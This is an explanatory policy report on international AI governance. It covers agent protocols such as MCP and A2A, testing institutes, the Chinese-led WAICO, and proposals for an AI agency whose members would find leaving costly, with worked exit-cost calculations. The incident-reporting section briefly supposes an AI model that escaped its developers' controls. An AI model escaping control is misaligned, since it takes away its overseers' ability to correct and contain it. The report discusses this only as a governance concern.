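| Agents from different companies | The Agent2Agent (A2A) project, under the same foundation as MCP |
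| Files that hold models and data | Companies and open-source projects; standards bodies for some media formats |
| Marks showing that content is AI-made | An industry coalition and some national governments |
| Methods of testing models | Government AI institutes, national standards agencies and international standards committees |
| Reports of AI incidents | National laws and voluntary schemes |

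Common file formats let a laboratory in Hangzhou publish a model that a company in Texas can run the same day. The American company Hugging Face created one widely used format, safetensors. Standards bodies have a larger role in media. JPEG AI, for example, compresses pictures with a neural network, and a phone can open these pictures only if its software follows the same specification. The ITU developed JPEG AI with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

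The best-known provenance marks come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or image generator attaches a digitally signed record of where a picture came from, and editing programs can add to it. A newspaper's software can then check the signatures. Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot. China has its own system, and since September 2025 its government has required AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and hidden ones in the file.

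Incident reporting is the least developed of these. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a voluntary reporting framework in 2025. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI told it about activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026).

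### How an assistant uses a foreign tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI applications a standard way to use outside tools and data. For example, a user in Nairobi might ask an assistant about the weather in San Francisco, and the assistant might get the forecast from a weather company's server in another country. MCP's *Architecture overview* sets out the messages for such a request.

1. **Discovery.** The assistant's software can ask the server which versions of the protocol and which features it supports. It may also skip this step. If it then uses a version the server doesn't support, the server replies with a list of those it does, and the software tries again.
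2. **The list of tools.** The software asks what tools the server offers. One is called "weather_current". The reply describes it in ordinary English and explains that it needs a location and can also take a choice of temperature units.
3. **The call.** The language model reads the description and picks the tool. The software sends the tool's name, "San Francisco" and the units.
4. **The result.** The server returns 68°F, partly cloudy, with a light west wind. The model uses this to answer the user.

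Any company can build either side of this exchange without asking a government for permission or joining a foundation. Differences between versions also do less harm than a mismatch does in the coordination game, because the two programs can look for a version they share, and if they have none, a programmer or an AI coding agent can write an adapter.

A2A lets one company's agent hand a task to another company's agent. Each agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do, and other agents read the card before delegating work.

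### Who controls the protocols

Anthropic created MCP and Google created A2A, but neither company owns its protocol now. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, set up the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic gave it MCP. A2A moved there in August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported.

The Agentic AI Foundation started with eight American companies in its top tier of members, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Total membership grew from fewer than 40 organisations to 247 by 13 August 2026 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). Some national laboratories and government agencies joined in the spring. Huawei and Lenovo had joined the second tier in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The United States has restricted Huawei's access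 to American technology since 2019, so rivalry between the American and Chinese governments has not kept companies from the two countries out of the same standards body.

Use has grown quickly too. Monthly downloads of the MCP software kits exceeded 97 million in late 2025, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). By July 2026, the main kits had close to 500 million downloads a month, according to the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These figures overstate the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

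MCP's maintainers, rather than the Agentic AI Foundation's paying members, decide what goes into the protocol. Anthropic wrote in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* that the maintainers would continue to run the project as before. The core maintainers, several of whom work for AI companies, met in December 2025 to plan a major revision and released it the following July. It removed the handshake that used to open every connection, so many developers had to change their programs. No government had a vote on the revision. The maintainers now promise to announce the removal of a feature at least twelve months in advance.

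An American foundation must obey American law, which gives the United States some control that other governments lack. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing legal compliance. They lost their official role, but Russians could still download and change the code. The United States can influence who helps write an open standard much more easily than who uses it.

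### What the standards bodies and the ITU do

ISO and IEC have a joint committee that writes AI standards, covering areas such as terminology, risk management and how organisations should manage AI. Its members are national standards bodies. China's is a government agency, but the American one, ANSI, is a private non-profit, so the US government has no membership to give up. A country that left would lose its experts' vote but could still buy the standards.

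The ITU has issued or is preparing more than 470 AI standards and related publications, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Much of this work concerns communications, such as managing 5G networks, predicting call quality or monitoring the radio spectrum. The union has also begun to work on AI agents, including how they communicate, how to manage their identities and what security threats they face. The standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law, and anyone can download most of them for free.

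In November 2026, ITU members made AI one of the union's priorities for the next four years. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the members agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills. None of this requires a company to use an ITU protocol. The United States, which had proposed keeping the union out of AI governance, can accept such a priority and let its companies keep using MCP.

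A government that left the ITU over the agency's AI work would lose its vote on the standards and, far more importantly, its right to file for satellites. Losing the AI work alone would do it little harm, but the radio register gives it a strong reason not to leave. A great power unhappy with the AI work therefore has good reason to stay and try to narrow it, as the United States did.

### The network of government AI institutes

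The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed it a year later.

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, in the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The tests covered mathematics problems, reading comprehension and exam questions in several languages. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how the teams recorded choices such as the limit on answer length. If one institute's limit cuts off a mathematics solution before the last line, the model fails a problem that it passes elsewhere.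 Shared methods matter because such differences can make results impossible to compare, even when the model and the questions are the same.

The network finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how independent testers should choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model to perform as well as it can. The members' next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

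The guidance is public, so a government that left could still use the methods, but it would no longer help draft the guidance or take part in joint tests. Even members sometimes skip these tests. The Australian government's account of a joint test on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), names nine participants, not including the United States. American officials still value their influence in the network. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote that its AI centre would use the discussions to advocate American interests, and that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of the centre's own work.

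China is not a member, so the network cannot offer the two leading AI powers a testing method that both have agreed to.

### The Chinese-led organisation and the UN's two new bodies

China has founded an intergovernmental organisation for AI, but it does not yet supply interoperability. Twenty-nine states signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, and the foreign ministry described the organisation as still being set up, according to a Chinese-language report by 曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

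WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists three priorities: training and joint research, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN's work. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

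If they did, WAICO could become the kind of rival body that makes exits from older organisations more likely. For now the division is incomplete, since Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the institute network, and Chinese companies help fund the foundation behind MCP. A separate Chinese protocol would also lock in few users as long as adapters could link it to the others.

The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The ITU helps run the secretariat for both. Neither body writes technical rules. The panel's members are experts, not states, so a government has no separate membership to end.

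| Body | Members in late 2026 | What a government would lose tomorrow by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 states | Its vote on voluntary AI standards, and its satellite filing rights |
| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU | A part in drafting guidance and in joint tests |
| WAICO | 38 founding states | Training, contacts and projects, many of them still planned |
| UN panel and dialogue | Experts on the panel; the dialogue is open to all UN members | Nothing, since there is no separate membership |

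### How AI measures against the four conditions

The table applies the four conditions that together make leaving costly to a great power.

| | Value grows with numbers | A leaver can be shut out | Bilateral deals are a poor substitute | Breaking the rules gains little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent protocols | Yes | No | No, adapters and open code are enough | Mostly, though fraudsters gain by posing as honest servers |
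| File formats | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Marks on AI-made content | Yes | Partly, if software rejects a country's signatures | Partly | No, propagandists gain by leaving marks off |
| Testing methods | Yes | Only from joint tests and unpublished results | No, two institutes can work together | Partly, since a government may favour its own companies |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, if reports are confidential | Partly, since a few countries host most leading developers | No, each gains by hiding its own incidents |

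Every item on the list meets the first condition, but none meets all four. Agent protocols and file formats are the closest to pure coordination problems, but they are also the easiest to copy. They are more like the Internet's protocols, which spread without an intergovernmental body, than like the ITU's frequency register.

Incident reports are harder to copy because a government can withhold them. The United States could learn a lot from a confidential report on a Chinese model that had escaped its controls, and China could learn as much from an American one. But each government would prefer to read the other's reports and keep its own embarrassing ones secret. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so a body that handled such reports would need a way to check that members weren't hiding incidents.

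### Will agents that trade and pay need an intergovernmental body?

Who supplies interoperability in AI could change as agents begin to make contracts across borders. Suppose a hotel in Lisbon tells its agent to buy 200 chairs at €60 each, a €12,000 order, from a manufacturer's agent in Vietnam. The hotel's agent orders 2,000 by mistake, for €120,000. The protocol transmitted the order correctly, so the dispute is about whether the agent acted for the hotel, whether the hotel had authorised it to spend that much, and who bears the extra €108,000.

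Engineers have acknowledged the first two of these problems. When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, it named agent identity, delegated authority and reputation among the subjects that still needed open standards. MCP has a similar difficulty. Ordinary web services usually register an application before they let it connect, but MCP has to link programs that have had no previous contact. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Paul Carleton, one of MCP's core maintainers, explained that attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access.

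Private projects have since supplied part of the answer. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, introduced signed cards (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it. The July revision of MCP requires software to check which login service issued an access code before using it, which blocks one way of diverting the code to an attacker. Google has also launched a payment protocol, AP2, in which a user signs a record of what the agent may buy. If the hotel had signed a limit of €15,000, the manufacturer's agent could have rejected the order.

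If there was no such limit, signatures can't settle who pays for the chairs. But courts already handle disputes over typing errors such as an extra zero, and card companies resolve many cross-border disputes through private contracts. Governments can also align their laws without creating an organisation that is hard to leave. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them, here the hotel. Portugal and Vietnam could each copy it into national law.

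Private rules are weakest where a victim has no contract with anyone. If a fraudster's AI agent empties a pensioner's bank account from abroad, the pensioner needs help from another country's police and courts, and a foundation in San Francisco can't compel them to give it. A cryptographic key also has to be tied to a real person or company, and governments keep the registers used to verify those identities. These are good reasons for governments to cooperate, though extradition and company registration already rely heavily on bilateral agreements and national law.

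The evidence so far that AI agents need shared identity rules is much stronger than the evidence that an intergovernmental body needs to write them. The case for such a body would be stronger if courts in two countries assigned the same loss to different parties, or if governments turned away foreign AI agents that lacked an official credential, but public examples of either are hard to find. The ITU's work on agent identity shows that its members expect demand for shared rules, but it may also reflect an organisation looking for new work.

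An official system might operate like the one for electronic passports. ICAO sets the format and runs a directory of the keys that border officers use to check the passports' signatures. Taiwan is outside ICAO, yet it issues electronic passports in the same format, and many countries accept them. If governments built a similar directory for AI agents, a state that left could probably keep using the format. Its companies would suffer only if other governments stopped accepting its signatures, and those governments would have little reason to do that to a large trading partner whose credentials they still trusted.

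## Design proposals: could an AI agency make leaving costly?

Companies and open-source foundations already supply most of the connections between AI systems, so an AI agency would have to offer its members something else that they could lose by leaving. The most detailed proposal would give members access to one another's markets. Others would offer chips, access to the best models or help using those models.

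### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose AI laws and enforcement meet a common minimum standard. Suppose a Canadian company trains a large model and wants to sell it to hospitals in Japan.

1. **Common standards.** The organisation and national regulators agree on what every member's law must cover. For example, a company might need a licence to train a model with more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations, and a data centre might need one if it has more than 1,000 AI chips.
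2. **National licence.** Before training, the company tells Canada's regulator what data and chips it will use. The company or an outside tester then checks the model for dangers, and the regulator sets conditions on its release.
3. **Certification of Canada.** The organisation examines Canada's laws and how reliably its regulator enforces them. It doesn't inspect the company.
4. **Market access.** Japanese law admits an AI product only if every country in its supply chain has a certificate. Japan may also refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to countries without one.
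5. **Compulsory enforcement.** In a stricter version, Japan keeps its own certificate only as long as its law contains these restrictions.

Trager and colleagues modelled this partly on ICAO and partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which checks countries' defences against money laundering. They wanted national regulators to deal with the companies because foreign inspectors might pass a leading company's methods to rivals in their own countries. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

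Governments would often rather let others bear the cost of sanctioning a violator, and compulsory enforcement is meant to solve this problem. If every member's law already contains the trade restrictions, governments have to act together to avoid imposing them. But Trager and colleagues warned that the departure of a key state could start a cascade, and that losing only a few large markets might be enough to start one.

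The import ban would also be hard to apply to many goods. Japan can find out who trained a model that a hospital rents over the Internet, but a customs officer inspecting a car can't see that an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes.

### Proposals before and since

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to ask whether AI needed one central body. They thought such a body could be more powerful and efficient than many small ones, but also slow and brittle, and that it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide participation. They warned that getting stuck with a badly designed central body could be worse than having none. The warning applies particularly to an agency that is costly to leave, because its members would find it harder to escape its mistakes.

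*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published a month before the certification proposal, divides the work among four possible institutions, one each for scientific consensus, standards, access to AI and safety research. It lists getting states to take part among the main difficulties of the standards body. As incentives, it suggests access to AI or computing power for states that join, and import restrictions.

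Later proposals rely more on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines an International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get access to peaceful nuclear technology if they accept inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an AI version in which a country could lose access to shared computing power for serious or repeated violations.

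The harshest exit terms are in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence. Only parties could hold the most important AI chips. A state could leave on twelve months' notice but would have to give up its AI infrastructure. The other parties would have to enforce this penalty, because a government that leaves in order to build forbidden AI has no reason to hand over its data centres voluntarily.

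Governments and companies have recently shown more interest in an AI agency. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a further appeal in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). OpenAI wanted China to be a member too, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

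### Five benefits an agency could offer

The "leading state" in the table is the one with the strongest AI companies, at present the United States.

| Benefit | Does its value grow with membership? | Who controls it? | Could the leading state supply itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates and market access | Yes, with each new market | Importing governments | At home; abroad it would need agreements |
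| Chips and computing power | Hardly, since members share a limited supply | The United States and a few supplier countries | Partly |
| Access to leading models | No | Companies and their home governments | Yes |
| Threat and incident information | Yes | The agency, if reports are confidential | Partly |
| Help in applying AI | Hardly; it depends on donors | The agency and its donors | Yes |

### Safety certificates and market access

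A company that sells an AI system in thirty countries could face thirty safety reviews. If all thirty accepted one certificate, the company would need only one review, and each country that joined later would make the certificate more useful. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) similarly argues that certified companies can enter foreign markets more easily and avoid paying twice for the same checks. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), countries can set up shared certification authorities that none could build alone.

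Of the five, this proposal is the closest to the arrangement among ICAO's members. It has the same weakness, because importing governments could keep accepting a former member's approvals under bilateral agreements. The leading state could probably cover most of its foreign sales with a few such agreements, the largest being with the European Union.

Certification doesn't necessarily require an intergovernmental agency either. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* proposes extending existing international networks of accreditation bodies, which assess the organisations that issue certificates. If these networks certified AI, a company could keep its certificate after its government left the agency.

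### Chips and computing power

Chips are much easier to withhold than standards, but the United States already withholds them on its own. Since 19 November 2026 it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American export rules. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

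The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It applies to Singapore even though Singapore belongs to the international network of government AI institutes.

Washington has also changed the terms repeatedly. It issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. In between, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, it began to consider exports of some chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Other countries might value an agency that offered steadier terms, but the United States would have to give up a power it now uses as it likes. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), reports that the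 Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule, which suggests that the White House would not easily leave such decisions to an agency.

An agency would also have few chips of its own to offer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. If the United States left, all the other countries together would have about a quarter. Chips are not a club good, because a chip one member is using isn't available to another, so new members would have to share the same supply. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for internationally coordinated management of chips and computing power and cites ICAO as a partial model, but ICAO has never had to allocate aircraft among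 countries.

But the United States can't make everything it needs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the advanced chips that American companies design, and it uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

### Access to leading models

Access to an AI model is easier to share than chips because many countries can use one model at once, although each user still needs computing power. A government can cut off that access quickly. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though Fable 5 was available again within weeks. SiliconANGLE also reported that OpenAI had agreed to offer its next models first to government-approved partners.

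An agency could promise access only if the United States agreed not to issue such orders, and members would have to trust Washington to keep that agreement. Belfield cites the atomic bomb as a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada helped the United States develop it, but after the war Washington excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb.

Countries without access can still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A UN scientific panel advised in November 2026 that countries can adapt these models to local needs or build narrower systems, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. That delay would hardly matter to a ministry that translates advice for farmers, but a bank could suffer badly if criminals had the newer model first.

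The models most worth offering to members are also the hardest to share safely. Ho and colleagues suggested that a Frontier AI Collaborative could give access to countries that accepted safety rules, but they recognised that sharing powerful general-purpose models could also spread dangerous abilities. The threat of losing access would not deter the leading state from leaving, because it would lose no models.

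### Threat and incident information

Each member sees different attacks and accidents, so this benefit does grow with membership. Suppose the leading state spots 70 percent of new AI-enabled attacks on its own and each of nine other members spots 20 percent. If each spots attacks independently, together they spot about 96 percent. If the leading state leaves, its share falls back to 70 percent, while the other nine together spot about 87 percent. The leading state loses more than they do, but it could recover most of its loss by signing agreements with four of them, raising its share to about 88 percent.

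The other members might not want to withhold information from a former member. If Korean investigators found a way to make an American model help with attacks, they would want the American company to fix it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) gives further reasons for government AI institutes to share information. Shared testing methods reduce conflicting demands on companies and make it less attractive for a developer to move to a country with weak standards. Both benefits depend on other countries receiving the information.

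### Help in applying AI

Poorer countries may gain the most from practical help. The UN panel listed data, computing power, skills and institutions among the things a country needs whichever models it uses. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) calls for financing, technical support and investment in infrastructure. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes three ways to help: sharing resources, access to AI or the profits from it.

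An agency could stop such help when a country left. But the leading state would be paying for the help, so it would save money by leaving, as the United States did when it left the WHO. A poor country could also look for help elsewhere, since China's organisation, WAICO, promises training and projects too. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China already strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A country that both powers want as a partner may get better terms by bargaining with each than by depending on a single agency.

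### If the state with the strongest companies left

Suppose state A has the strongest AI companies and leaves an agency like the one Trager and colleagues proposed. The figures that follow are illustrative.

A's companies sell $400 billion of AI services a year. After A leaves, the remaining members block half of these companies' sales in their markets. They exempt the other half because hospitals and banks can't replace those services quickly. Each dollar of blocked sales costs the companies only 50 cents of profit because they no longer have to pay to run the service. Leaving is worth $25 billion a year to the companies because they avoid the cost of certification and can release models sooner. Customers in the member countries lose 30 cents for every dollar of blocked sales because the substitutes are worse.

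| | 20% of revenue comes from members | 60% of revenue comes from members |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in members' markets | $80 billion | $240 billion |
| Blocked sales | $40 billion | $120 billion |
| Lost profit | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| Net effect on A's companies | Gain of $5 billion | Loss of $35 billion |
| Loss to members' customers | $12 billion | $36 billion |

The companies break even when 25 percent of their revenue comes from members. The agency loses A's dues either way. More seriously, it can no longer vouch for the strongest models, though people in member countries may still use them or be harmed by their misuse.

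At 60 percent, leaving looks like a bad mistake, but the members also depend heavily on A. Their own customers would lose $36 billion a year, so governments would face pressure to grant more exemptions. If they blocked only 10 percent of sales, A's companies would lose $12 billion of profit but still gain $13 billion overall. Members would have to block at least about 21 percent of sales to make leaving unprofitable.

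Governments have made such an exception before. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear technology, normally requires a buyer to accept international inspection of all its nuclear sites. In 2008, after US lobbying, it exempted India, a large potential market that had never joined the NPT.

Compulsory enforcement would discourage exemptions, because a member that granted them would lose its own certificate. But some members might then prefer to follow A out. If those that left accounted for $160 billion of the $240 billion in sales, only $80 billion would remain in members' markets. That would put A in the first column of the table, and its exit, which at first cost its companies $35 billion a year, would earn them $5 billion a year. The cascade that Trager and colleagues feared could happen this way.

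### Why limits on dangerous AI are harder to keep

The example of state A assumes that safety rules are a routine burden. If the agency also limits dangerous AI development, a state might leave to gain something much larger, such as a lasting military or economic lead. States would then face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state could gain by leaving even if it valued the common standards.

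*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using AI chips to enforce agreements, models a leading state's choice between staying in an agreement and racing to build AI. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the state values staying in an equal agreement at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and either losing the race or a global catastrophe at 0. It has an 80 percent chance of winning.

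- If the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, leaving is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, so the state should stay.
- If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, leaving is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.08, so the state should leave.

Two governments with the same lead could therefore decide differently because their advisers disagree about the danger. The paper finds that staying can make sense even for a state with an 80 percent chance of winning. It also suggests that trailing states could offer the leader concessions. In the example, they would have to raise the value of the agreement from 1 to more than 1.08, perhaps by giving the leader more votes or a larger share of the profits.

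The size of the lead can change after states sign. With the lower risk of catastrophe, a state with a 50 percent chance of winning would get only 0.675 by leaving, so it would willingly join. If a breakthrough then raised its chance to 80 percent, it would want to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also notes that states' incentives when they join may depend heavily on the gap between the leader and the next state.

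### Could trade or chip supplies hold the leader to a limit?

An agency could make any state that abandons the limit give up the agency's technical benefits too. In the example with the lower risk, the leading state gains 0.08 by leaving. It would still leave if certificates and incident reports were worth 0.05 to it, but would stay if they were worth 0.1. Market access is probably the only one of the five benefits that could be worth that much to it, and only if other members would follow through on closing their markets.

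The certification proposal covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues left out military and intelligence systems because they expected arms control to take longer, and they hoped civilian rules would prepare the way for it. A government could therefore keep its companies certified while rapidly developing military AI in secret. This would give it less reason to leave the agency, but the agency would not limit the most dangerous work.

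Members that supply the leader could also put pressure on it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint AI project modelled on INTELSAT. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries that are essential to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the United States left, those four could in principle stop selling it machines, materials and memory chips.

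This would work slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running and the United States would still have most of the world's computing power for some time. If it had expected to double its computing power within a year, a complete cut-off would leave it with half of what it had planned, which might still be enough to win a short race. The suppliers also depend on American customers, software and components, and some depend on American military protection. They could join the United States in cutting off another country much more easily than they could cut off the United States.

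### The risk of driving members out of the useful part

Tying safety limits to technical benefits can also backfire. Suppose a state gains 2 from common certificates and loses 3 from a limit on its AI development. If the agency insists on both, the state is better off leaving. If it can have the certificates alone, it stays and refuses the limit. The tie works when a state gains more from the certificates than it loses from the limit. This is least likely for the leading state, because it has the most to gain from ignoring the limit and can replace more of the benefits.

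A state that left the agency would have other bodies to join. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements, judging WAICO by its stated plans. They found that no established international body combined a focus on development with membership open to any state, whatever its values. If an agency made its useful services conditional on strict limits, WAICO could attract members by offering similar services without those limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* raises the related worry that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

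Several proposals therefore keep some of the functions apart. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) has separate layers for sovereignty, access, and extreme risks. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) puts a shared testing framework and a framework for access to AI infrastructure in different annexes of one plan. Ho and colleagues proposed four institutions, which could also have different members, although they suggested using access to AI to reward states that accepted the rules.

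Nuclear energy offers a precedent for separate memberships. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, but all three have stayed in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works on reactor safety as well as inspections. If an AI agency had separate memberships, a state that rejected the limits might likewise keep exchanging incident reports, but it would lose no technical benefits by rejecting them.
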